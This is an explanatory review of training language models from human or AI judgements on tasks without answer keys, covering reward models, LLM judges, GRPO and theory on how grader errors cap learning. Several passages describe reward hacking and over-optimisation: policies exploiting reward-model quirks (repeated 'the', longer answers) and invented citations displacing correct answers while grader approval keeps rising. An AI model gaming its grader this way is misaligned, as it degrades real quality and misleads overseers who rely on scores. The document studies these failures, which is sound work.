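# Reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback on tasks without checkable answers: how far the grader limits the model

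## How training on human or AI judgements works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People read pairs of answers written by a model and pick the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they picked. In a variant, a second model does the picking. Developers use both methods mainly for work that has no answer key, such as advice, summaries, legal analysis, research plans and fiction. They can train models another way on sums and computer programs, because a machine can check the results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, still describe training on human or AI feedback as the predominant method where quality can't be checked directly.

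A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. It can then continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions. The *RLHF Book*, a textbook on the subject, gives an example in which a user types the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, before any further training, supplies the name and then continues with fragments of what looks like web-page filler. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Developers call this further training "post-training". It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and RLHF comes afterwards.

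Imitation alone teaches the model to copy poor examples along with good ones, and it penalises a harmless choice of synonym in the same way as an invented fact. RLHF addresses both weaknesses. Good examples are also expensive because they require people who can write them. RLHF only requires people who can recognise good work, and someone who could not write a fine summary may still recognise one.

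In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts to produce high-reward behaviour more often. The program being trained is called the *policy*, which here is the language model. The *grader* supplies the reward and may be a person, a model that imitates people's choices, or a language model instructed to mark the work.

### From comparisons to a reward model

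Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI developed much of the modern procedure in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They chose summarisation because no automatic measure captures the quality of a summary well. The usual measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference. It agreed with human raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained on human feedback.

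For each post, the team sampled summaries from several sources, including the current policy, its earlier version and the original human-written summaries. Hired raters compared these in pairs and picked the better of the two. The published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the training that followed required scores for a million summaries. Raters could not have read them all, so a model scored them instead.

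That stand-in is the *reward model*: a model trained on comparisons to output a number predicting which answer the raters would prefer. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the summarising model itself, adding a final layer that produces a single score. Write r(x, a) for the score of answer a to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired contests, turns two scores into a probability:

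P(raters prefer a to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If a is the answer that the rater chose, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), averaged over all the comparisons.

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The gap is 1, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31, and the update would have pushed the two scores towards each other. If the chosen answer had scored 3 points higher than the rejected one, the probability would have been 0.95 and the loss 0.05.

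The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The team therefore set the zero point by convention, at the average score of the human-written summaries. The gap between two scores reflects how *often* raters prefer one answer, and is a poor measure of how *much* better that answer is. A trivial flaw that every rater spots produces a larger gap than a serious error that most raters miss, and the missed error can leave the worse answer with the higher score.

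Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to a wide range of requests and produced InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors. To get more comparisons from each reading, they asked raters to rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Two raters comparing the same pair agreed about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted choices with 72% accuracy for the raters whose rankings it was trained on and 70% for other raters. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the largest policy it graded had 175 billion, so even in this early work the grader could be much smaller than the model it was training.

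### Maximising the score without drifting too far

With a reward model in hand, the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. Both OpenAI teams used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). They did not maximise the raw score, however. The quantity they maximised, averaged over prompts x and the policy's own answers y, was

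r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the policy now gives the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For example, an answer might score 2.0 and be twenty times as likely under the policy as under the starting model. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.3 and the answer counts for about 1.7. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's output has moved from the starting model's.

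Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single way of answering and keeps its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The scores mean little outside that range. OpenAI calls the reward model "only a proxy" for what people prefer, and the team found that optimising the policy too hard for the reward model's scores eventually made the summaries worse, a failure known as over-optimisation.

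Within those limits, the method worked well. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback wrote summaries that raters preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times the size. Raters therefore judged the feedback model's summaries better overall than the human ones it had started by copying. The feedback models also picked up the raters' tendency to favour longer summaries, and drifted to the longest length allowed. Controlling for length lowered the larger feedback model's preference rate from about 70% to 65%, so length explains less than half of the gain.

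InstructGPT gave a similar result on a far wider range of work. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and preferred the full-sized version to GPT-3 85% of the time. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The model had therefore not merely learned the quirks of the 40 people who supplied that data. The comparison does not show whether the answers were better in ways that no such rater could see.

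### A model in place of the raters

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model, rather than a person, compares responses. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without using any human labels for harm.

The team began with an assistant that RLHF had made helpful, but which would help with almost anything. In the first stage, they gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then asked it to criticise each answer using a written principle and rewrite it. In one example, the model first recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then criticises its answer as an invasion of privacy and rewrites it to advise against the idea. The team repeated this cycle four times per prompt, drawing at random from 16 principles,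 and trained a fresh model to imitate the revised answers.

The second stage is RLHF, except that a model instead of a person compares the answers to harmful prompts. The new model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate "feedback model" is given the prompt, both answers and a principle, such as preferring the answer that a wise and friendly person would more likely give, and must choose A or B. The team recorded the probability that the feedback model gave to each letter, so a label might be 0.8 for A. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. The feedback model produced 182,831 comparisons. The team then fitted a reward model and optimised the policy against it, as in ordinary RLHF.

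The feedback model took over the job of judging harm, for which a short list of principles can provide much of the guidance needed. People still wrote those principles, which Bai and colleagues admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way, and the worked examples that showed the feedback model how to judge. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and supplied all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, which were used to train the same reward model as the harm judgements.

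Human raters found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. Part of that advantage arose because the raters in the final test were told to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. The result shows that model-made labels are good enough to train for harmlessness, but it is weaker evidence that they are better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

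Bai and colleagues distilled the feedback model's choices into a reward model. Developers can also skip that step and use an *LLM judge*, a large language model that reads an answer and writes a verdict or a score, with or without reasoning first. Liu and colleagues trained judges that score each answer from 0 to 9 or compare two answers directly. A judge that reasons first can use as much compute as the policy, or more, because it must work through every answer the policy writes.

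A judge often grades an answer using a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that it checks one by one. Developers often write a separate rubric for each prompt. On a question about a child's fever, for example, an answer might gain points for asking the child's age and lose more for suggesting an unsafe dose. Rubrics are now a common way to train models on medical and scientific questions.

### How scores become updates

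Many current systems replace PPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO needs an additional model, about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect on each prompt, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an easy question. GRPO drops that model. It has the policy answer the same prompt several times and uses the group's average as the yardstick. Each answer receives an *advantage*:

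advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose a judge scores four answers to one legal question 8, 6, 5 and 5. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update makes every token of the first answer more likely, including those in its weak sentences, and every token of the last two less likely. The second answer has no effect because its score is exactly average.

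Now suppose the judge gives all four answers a 6. Every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. If the grader misses a large difference between the answers, such as one of them relying on a statute that Parliament repealed years ago, the policy gets no signal about it.

Because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, marks of 6.1, 6.0, 5.95 and 5.95 produce exactly the same advantages as 8, 6, 5 and 5. This matters most when a grader gives finely spaced marks. Liu and colleagues avoid coarse whole-number marks by averaging a judge's possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. That makes exact ties rare, but GRPO then magnifies whatever small gaps remain, and some of those will be noise in the judge.

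Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated the strength of the update in the simplest case, where each answer is either right or wrong. If k answers out of a group of G are right, the strength is √(k(G − k)) / G. For a group of four, this is 0.5 when two are right, 0.43 when one or three are, and zero when all four are right or all four are wrong. Hard problems often produce such unanimous groups. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time will get all four answers wrong in about 81% of groups. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update.

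*DAPO* (2025) proposed discarding such groups and sampling other prompts until the batch is full of mixed ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, still recommends this for mathematics, even though the work of generating the discarded answers is wasted. The filter saves computing, but on a task without an answer key it cannot recover a difference that the grader missed, because the scores within a group are identical both when the answers are equally good and when the grader fails to tell them apart.

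The policy also limits what training can achieve, because the method can reinforce only what the policy already writes. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, training raised the accuracy of the majority answer among many samples, but not the chance that at least one sample was right. The training had made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

### When a machine can check the answer

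Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the output. *Tulu 3* (2024), which named the method, gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for an incorrect one, minus the usual KL penalty. Its training set had roughly 30,000 prompts. Some were school-level and competition mathematics problems, where a program compared the final answer with the key. The rest were instructions with constraints, where a program tested whether the text met them.

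The gains in that first trial were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on a test of school mathematics, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. In a side experiment, the team added a reward model's score to the mechanical check. The results became noisier, and the check alone did better on the school mathematics test.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the tasks that suit the method: mathematics and formal logic with proof checkers, code with unit tests, factual questions with a database, and games with a winner. It says the main advantage over RLHF is that there is no reward-model error. The check itself can still be flawed, since an incorrect program may pass a limited set of tests.

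### Verifiability as a matter of degree

Most kinds of work are only partly checkable. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

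Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task rises in proportion to how verifiable the task is. Five conditions make up verifiability in this sense:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check tracks real quality closely;
- the check can rank solutions by degree, beyond a bare pass or fail.

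Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gives a similar but shorter list: the model must be able to start again, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each.

The "law" is a rule of thumb, and nobody has measured the proportion. Wei's main evidence is that most of the benchmarks AI has solved were easy to verify. But Wei also says that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so few popular benchmarks contain the hard-to-verify tasks on which the rule could have failed.

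The conditions still help show where the difficulty lies. Code ranks near the top of the scale. Tests run in seconds and in parallel, and they track quality well for the things they cover, but they do not measure whether the next programmer will be able to read the code. Medicine is mixed. A diagnosis that a laboratory later confirmed can serve as an answer key, but advice to a patient with several illnesses is harder to score because the outcomes take months to appear and have many other causes. In law, a database can confirm that a cited case exists, and a program can count the days to a deadline. But competent lawyers disagree about whether an argument is sound, and a court's eventual ruling comes late and provides only one noisy judgement. Fiction ranks last. A program can check the length of a story or the form of a sonnet, but readers do not agree on what makes a story good, so fiction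 fails the first condition.

How easily tasks can be checked varies at least as much within each field as between fields, and it can change for a given task. Wei points out that preparation makes checking easier, because an answer key or a well-designed set of tests takes effort to create once and can then be used to grade any number of attempts. This preparation requires expertise. For training purposes, a *non-verifiable task* is one for which no easy and reliable mechanical check of quality exists yet.

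### The bottleneck claim

For tasks without checkable answers, the reward has to come from a judgement, and the bottleneck claim is that the quality of this judgement limits what the model can learn. In its strong form, the claim is that a policy can become no better at a task than its grader can recognise. On this view, improvement stops once the policy's answers differ only in ways the grader cannot detect, which happens early if the grader is a language model much like the policy. In its weaker forms, the claim is that a poor grader slows learning, holds back some skills and not others, or biases the policy towards the grader's preferences, without setting a fixed ceiling. Willison (2024) records a blunt version from Karpathy, who called the reward model "just a vibe check", meaning that it measures what raters tend to like rather than whether the problem has been solved. Bai and colleagues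 make a related point about their own programme, saying that AI supervision can keep working if the supervisor's capability grows in proportion to that of the model it supervises and the supervisor stays true to its developers' aims.

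## What theory says about learning from an imperfect grader

### The argument from Go

The best-known argument for the bottleneck claim compares chatbots with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of Go. AlphaGo trained by playing many games and was rewarded for winning. Karpathy (2024), in *RLHF is just barely RL*, imagined training it with RLHF instead. Developers would collect perhaps 100,000 human comparisons of pairs of board positions, fit a reward model to them, and train the program to score well on that model.

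Karpathy expected little from such a program. A position can look strong to people and still lose, so the score would sometimes reward losing positions. The much worse problem, he thought, was that a reward model with billions of parameters, fitted to a limited set of positions, would give some strange positions a very high score by accident, and a program searching for high scores would find them. The same thing happens in language models. After too much training, a policy may answer many prompts with a string of repeated "the"s because the reward model happens to give that answer a very high score. Developers can train the reward model to score those answers low, but the policy then finds others. Karpathy argued that RLHF can therefore run for only a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

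The comparison with Go shows that a true reward works better than a substitute where both exist, but it doesn't show how far the substitute can take a model when there is no true reward. A computer can easily check who has won a game of Go, so training doesn't require opinions about board positions. Summarising an article and telling a joke, two of Karpathy's own examples, have no such check.

One version of the argument, common on internet forums, is that when a language model grades a fuzzy task, such as fiction or business advice, training optimises for what looks good to that model. On this view, more intensive training widens the gap between what looks good and what is good. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, that human feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve models as they approach human ability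 in a field.

These arguments run together three different limits:

- an *ability ceiling*: the policy cannot become better at the task than the grader is at doing it;
- a *discernment ceiling*: the policy cannot improve beyond the point where the grader can tell better answers from worse ones;
- a *time limit*: training can run only so long before the grader's errors do more harm than its correct judgements do good.

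### Learning from a grader of no greater ability

We can test the ability ceiling with a small calculation. Suppose a policy answers a certain kind of question correctly 30% of the time, and a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are right, and the grader accepts 270 of them. The other 700 are wrong, and the grader accepts 140 of them. Of the 410 accepted answers, 270, or 66%, are right. If training makes the policy's answers match the distribution of accepted answers, its accuracy rises from 30% to 66%.

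This calculation doesn't depend on how often the grader could answer the questions itself. The grader could be the same model under a different instruction, with the same 30% success rate. The ability ceiling is therefore false as a general rule. Karpathy concedes this, and one of his favourite explanations for why RLHF helps at all is that people can pick out a good poem more easily than they can write one.

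The result of a second round depends on the kind of errors the grader makes. If the errors are random and independent in each round, like slips of attention, the same filter works again. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4.5, which is 90% divided by 20%, so accuracy goes from 66% to about 90% and then to 97%. If the grader always errs on the same answers, the policy has already learned to produce only answers that the grader accepts, so the second round rejects nothing and accuracy stays at 66%.

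Systematic errors therefore limit how much the model can learn, while random errors only weaken the filter and slow training. But if the grader accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the model learns nothing from it, no matter how many rounds it trains.

An LLM judge's errors are probably closer to the systematic kind. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed only 8% of its verdicts when asked again with its output free to vary. Some of the repeated verdicts were surely correct, but a judge this consistent will also repeat most of its mistakes, so asking it again will not remove them.

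The ability ceiling does hold when the grader answers each question itself and marks others by whether they agree. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved this for yes-or-no questions in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose the grader is right on 80 questions out of 100. One model is right on those 80 and 5 more, and a better model is right on those 80 and 15 more. The grader marks down every answer that corrects one of its mistakes, so the model with 85 right answers scores 95 and the model with 95 right answers scores 85. This reverses the ranking, and training on those marks would push a policy back towards the grader's mistakes. The proof assumes that the better models are right wherever the grader is right. With real models and multiple-choice questions, Dorner and colleagues found rankings that were badly scrambled but not fully reversed. Using an LLM judge that drafts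 its own legal opinion and marks others against it would carry a similar risk.

### How far discernment reaches

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the filtering in the example above into a definition. Write J(f) for the average quality of the answers that policy f produces. A grader g scores those answers, and the scores determine how much weight each answer gets. The *generation–verification gap* is the improvement that results:

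gap(f, g) = J(f, with its answers reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

The gap in the example is 66 − 30 = 36 percentage points. A strong policy has little room to improve, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the distance to a perfect score. In the example, the relative gap is 36/70, or 51%.

A round of training helps only if three conditions hold. First, the policy's answers must vary in quality, because a grader cannot select better answers when all are equally good. Second, the weights must carry information about quality. If they correlate positively with quality on every prompt, the gap is positive. Third, training must make the policy reproduce the reweighted answers. If it does so with an error of at most ε, the policy improves by at least gap − ε in that round.

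Song and colleagues then measured the gap for models that graded their own answers on tasks with known solutions. On trivia questions, it was under one percentage point for Qwen-2 models of every size, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly, because a model that has never learned a fact cannot recognise it either. Small sudoku puzzles are easier to check than to solve, but this helps only if the grader can do the check. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 gained nothing from grading itself, while the 72-billion-parameter version gained 17 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 9%.

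The gap also grew when the same policy was paired with a stronger grader, and shrank when the same grader was paired with a stronger policy, because the stronger policy's remaining errors were harder to detect. This supports a weak version of the bottleneck claim, in which a policy learns less from a given grader as the policy improves.

When training was repeated on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and it did not last noticeably longer for the larger models. The models still seem to have had more to learn at that point. Song and colleagues also measured how often at least one answer out of many was right, and for large numbers of answers this fell from round to round. On some questions, the models had stopped producing right answers that they used to find occasionally. Song and colleagues suggest that the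 models could not verify rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones, which is what systematic errors would produce.

The measurements come from models that had no post-training and graded themselves, so they do not establish a limit for graders in general. Trivia, sudoku and school mathematics also have answer keys, so the size of the gap on expert work needs to be measured separately. *Note on something from the superalignment section of Leopold Aschenbrenner's recent blog*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, says that judging is very likely somewhat easier than doing, but that it is harder to show the advantage is large enough to matter.

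Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, modelled the whole course of self-training. They compare a "solver", which is the model giving one ordinary answer, with a "verifier", which is the same model choosing the best of several of its own answers. They measure each by the model's uncertainty about the answer, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so lower is better. Write S for the solver's uncertainty, V for the verifier's, and t for training time:

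dS/dt = −αE, dV/dt = −βE, where E ≈ k(S − V) − b

The difference between solver and verifier drives both to improve. The constants α and β set how fast each one does so, and k and b describe how strongly the difference acts. Sun and colleagues assume that the verifier starts ahead and that the solver improves faster. The difference then shrinks exponentially, and the solver levels off at

S(final) = [ αV(0) − βS(0) + αb/k ] / (α − β)

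Suppose S starts at 1.0, V starts at 0.6, and b is zero. If the solver improves three times as fast as the verifier, the two meet at 0.4. If the verifier does not improve, so that β is zero, the solver stops at the verifier's starting value of 0.6. The solver's limit therefore changes when the verifier improves, and the strong form of the bottleneck claim corresponds to the case where the verifier does not.

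The equations closely fitted the training curves of a small model, Phi-4-mini, over ten passes through its training questions. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 45% on competition mathematics and from 73% to 89% on school mathematics. The fit is modest evidence for the equations, because an exponential curve with adjustable constants will match most quantities that rise or fall and then level off. Sun and colleagues call their approach phenomenological, meaning it describes the curve without deriving it from how networks learn. Low uncertainty is also a risky stand-in for quality where no answer key exists, since a model can grow confident in a mistake, although accuracy and confidence rose together in these experiments.

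Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the verifier's choices with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On competition mathematics, this raised the final accuracy of two small models by about 1 and 3 percentage points. On school mathematics, it barely changed one model's accuracy and slightly lowered the other's. Both models had already reached about 89% there by training on their own answers, and DeepSeek-V3 scored only 91%, so its answers could add little.

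The wider literature is consistent with these results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that self-training works where answers are checkable and degrades where they are not. It identifies the evaluator as the one bottleneck that recurs everywhere. Measurement may explain part of this pattern, because improvement is also easiest to demonstrate on tasks with a good check.

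The gap and the solver–verifier equations leave open two possible ways past a discernment ceiling, both of which the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People can raise the ceiling by using AI assistance to judge answers that they could not judge alone. Or developers can train the model on tasks that people judge well and rely on it to carry the skill over to tasks that they judge badly. Song and colleagues also allow for such a carry-over, but the only extra gains in their experiments came from better formatting. Weak-to-strong experiments, which train a strong model on a weaker one's judgements, test for this carry-over directly.

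### What comparisons leave out

A policy can also fall short of what its grader can discern. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) proved in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that training on unlimited, error-free comparisons between answers can still produce a policy far worse than the best one available.

Their proof treats a pretrained model as a fixed stock of strategies, and training as learning which strategy to use on which prompt. There are far more possible prompts than strategies, and the model cannot tell every prompt apart, so it must treat many of them alike. In their simplest example, the model has to use one strategy for three different prompts. The following scores fit that example:

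| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quick and direct | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| B: specialised | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C: slow and careful | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

Strategy C is clearly the best overall, but a grader that only compares answers will prefer A to C on two prompts out of three. Standard RLHF amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which a strategy gets two points for each prompt where it ranks first, one where it ranks second and none where it ranks last. A gets four points, C three and B two, so training selects A. The comparisons don't capture that C was only one point worse than A in quality on each of the two prompts it lost, and nine points better on the one it won.

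The general theorem shows that, for every pretrained model of this kind and every training method that uses only comparisons, there is some measure of quality on which the trained policy falls short of the best attainable. The factor by which it falls short grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, so with 100 times as many strategies, the guaranteed worst case is ten times as bad. The theorem covers only the worst case and does not show that medical advice or fiction comes close to it.

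Zhao and colleagues give one reason to expect the problem in practice. Models that reason well often go back and check their work, which, much like strategy C, helps on hard problems and wastes the reader's time on easy ones. For each of 50 reasoning questions, mostly from mathematics, they found one correct answer with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Human raters might choose differently, though, and readers may reasonably prefer the shorter of two correct answers. Developers can also avoid the penalty for backtracking by showing the grader only the final answer.

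Disagreement between raters can supply some of the missing information. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the size of the majority shows how much better the preferred answer is. Zhao and colleagues argue that this assumption is hard to verify, and they prove that the problem remains under another plausible pattern of disagreement. The assumption fails for trivial flaws that every rater spots.

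Numerical scores are a more reliable way around the impossibility theorem. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor, and the number of scores it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for elections in which voters and candidates are points in a space and voters prefer the nearest candidate. If the method can use the strength of each voter's preferences, the winner is at most twice as bad as the best candidate. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an LLM judge that marks answers from 0 to 9, provided that its marks reflect real differences in quality, though the judge's systematic errors remain.

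### How long training can run

The time limit follows from mixing the two kinds of error. Take the earlier grader, which accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Suppose that one wrong answer in ten is of a type that it always accepts, such as a confident answer with an invented citation. It accepts the other wrong answers by chance, one time in nine, which keeps the overall rate at 20%. It also rejects right answers by chance, one time in ten. Repeated filtering then gives these results:

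| Rounds of training | Answers the grader accepts | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 30% |
| 1 | 78% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 76% |
| 5 | 93% | 72% |
| 10 | 94% | 60% |
| 22 | 97% | 30% |

The policy improves for two rounds and then declines, while the grader's approval keeps rising. By round 22 all the progress is gone. Each round removes a few right answers by chance but none of the answers with invented citations, so these gradually replace the right ones. This is a small example of over-optimisation, and the grader's column doesn't show where it begins.

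Accuracy eventually declines when the grader rates some bad answers above good ones, and the decline starts sooner when that preference is stronger. If the grader accepted every right answer, the invented citations would have no advantage, and accuracy would level off at 81%. The KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point, helps prevent bad answers from dominating but also reduces improvement somewhat.

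Learning speed matters when training time is limited, and a model can learn slowly even from an accurate grader. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies *reward variance*, which measures how widely a grader's scores spread over the answers that the policy is likely to give. Accuracy depends only on whether the grader puts answers in the right order, so a grader can order every pair correctly and still give all the likely answers nearly the same score.

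Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average quality of answers by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. When the scores barely differ, PPO and related methods make only tiny updates, and the proof shows that the updates cannot grow quickly later. In extreme cases, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with one that orders almost every pair wrongly, because the second gives one good answer a much higher score than everything else.

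They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a separate high-quality reward model as the reference grader. One of the training graders ranked every pair as the reference did, but its scores were closer together. Five others ranked the policy's own answers correctly only 59% to 66% of the time but spread their scores more widely. The policy improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate grader than with less accurate ones. Across the six graders, score variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the data, while accuracy correlated negatively. For the first couple of passes, training with an inaccurate grader improved the policy more than training with the reference grader. With longer training, true quality under the inaccurate graders levelled off sooner, and it can eventually fall.

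Variance therefore matters most early in training, and accuracy matters more later. The best grader also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers and nearly identical scores to another's. In their experiments, different policies did best with different reward models, so ranking graders by accuracy alone can mislead developers.

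The theory simplifies training by assuming exact updates rather than estimates from samples. Some of the proofs also give every possible answer its own adjustable number, which no real language model does. GRPO would also largely undo a uniform squeezing of the scores, because it divides by the spread of scores within each group.

### Measuring whether the policy has really improved

The training grader's score can keep rising while quality falls, so developers need another measure to know when to stop training. An LLM judge alone is a poor one. For policies with true success rates of 30%, 66% and 90%, the grader in the earlier example would give rates of 41%, 66% and 83%, overrating the weakest policy and underrating the strongest.

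Correcting for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, is easy but can make the judge worse. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, the correction helped on a test where human verdicts did not favour length. On another test, where the reference ranking also favoured longer and more detailed answers, the corrected judge recovered 52% of the top two answers, down from 58%. Without trusted labels, nobody can tell which situation applies.

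A more general method has the judge mark a large set of answers and experts mark a small sample of them. It then corrects the judge's average mark on the whole set by the average difference between the judge's and experts' marks on the sample. The corrected average is unbiased whatever the judge's faults, and a good judge makes it more precise than an average of the experts' marks alone.

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much precision the judge can add. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' verdicts. With unlimited free verdicts from the judge, each expert label is worth at most

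1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge. When the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated model is right, and at least half the time, ρ² cannot exceed one half. Each label is then worth at most two, so the judge can save at most half of the expert work. For the policy that is right 90% of the time, the example grader agrees with the truth 89% of the time and ρ² is about 0.32. A hundred expert labels plus any number of its verdicts are worth at most 147 labels.

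The limit applies even to judges that agree closely with experts. A judge that agrees with them 85% of the time can still misstate a model's success rate by up to 15 percentage points in either direction, and leading models often differ by only a few points. Dorner and colleagues found that pass-or-fail verdicts could at best save less than half the labels on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of chatbot answers, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge express degrees of confidence helped somewhat, but the limit still held for the strongest models.

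The limit assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, using it can cut the number of expert labels needed by up to a factor of four, and the saving can be much larger for tasks that are far easier to judge than to do. The proof also assumes that experts label a random sample, and choosing the sample better may save a little more. The limit applies equally to hired raters who are less reliable than experts. Most importantly, it concerns measuring a model's average performance. A judge that is nearly useless for that may still separate good answers from bad well enough to train on, as the example grader does when it takes a policy from 30% to 66%.

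## How well people and models judge expert work

How much a policy can learn depends on how often its grader errs and whether the grader repeats the same errors. Researchers can measure both without training a model by having several people or models judge the same work and comparing their verdicts. When there is no answer key, researchers usually check a grader's verdicts against an expert's. Experts also disagree with one another, so a grader's score means little unless we know how much experts agree.

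### Agreement between experts

InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time on pairs of answers to everyday requests. Some of the oldest evidence on expert work comes from law, because law schools have long graded essays that allow more than one defensible answer. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how to grade written legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, which means that roughly 58% of the variation in grades came from differences between the essays and the rest from the graders. Averaging all 17 professors' grades raised the reliability to 0.96.

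The second figure follows from the first by the standard formula for averaging k graders, each with reliability r:

reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r at 0.58, the average of three graders' marks has a reliability of 0.81, and the average of 17 has a reliability of 0.96. But averaging cancels only the errors that graders do not share. Nagl also reports that grades rise with the length of an answer, legible handwriting and legal jargon. If all 17 professors reward length, they may agree closely, but averaging their grades will not remove that bias.

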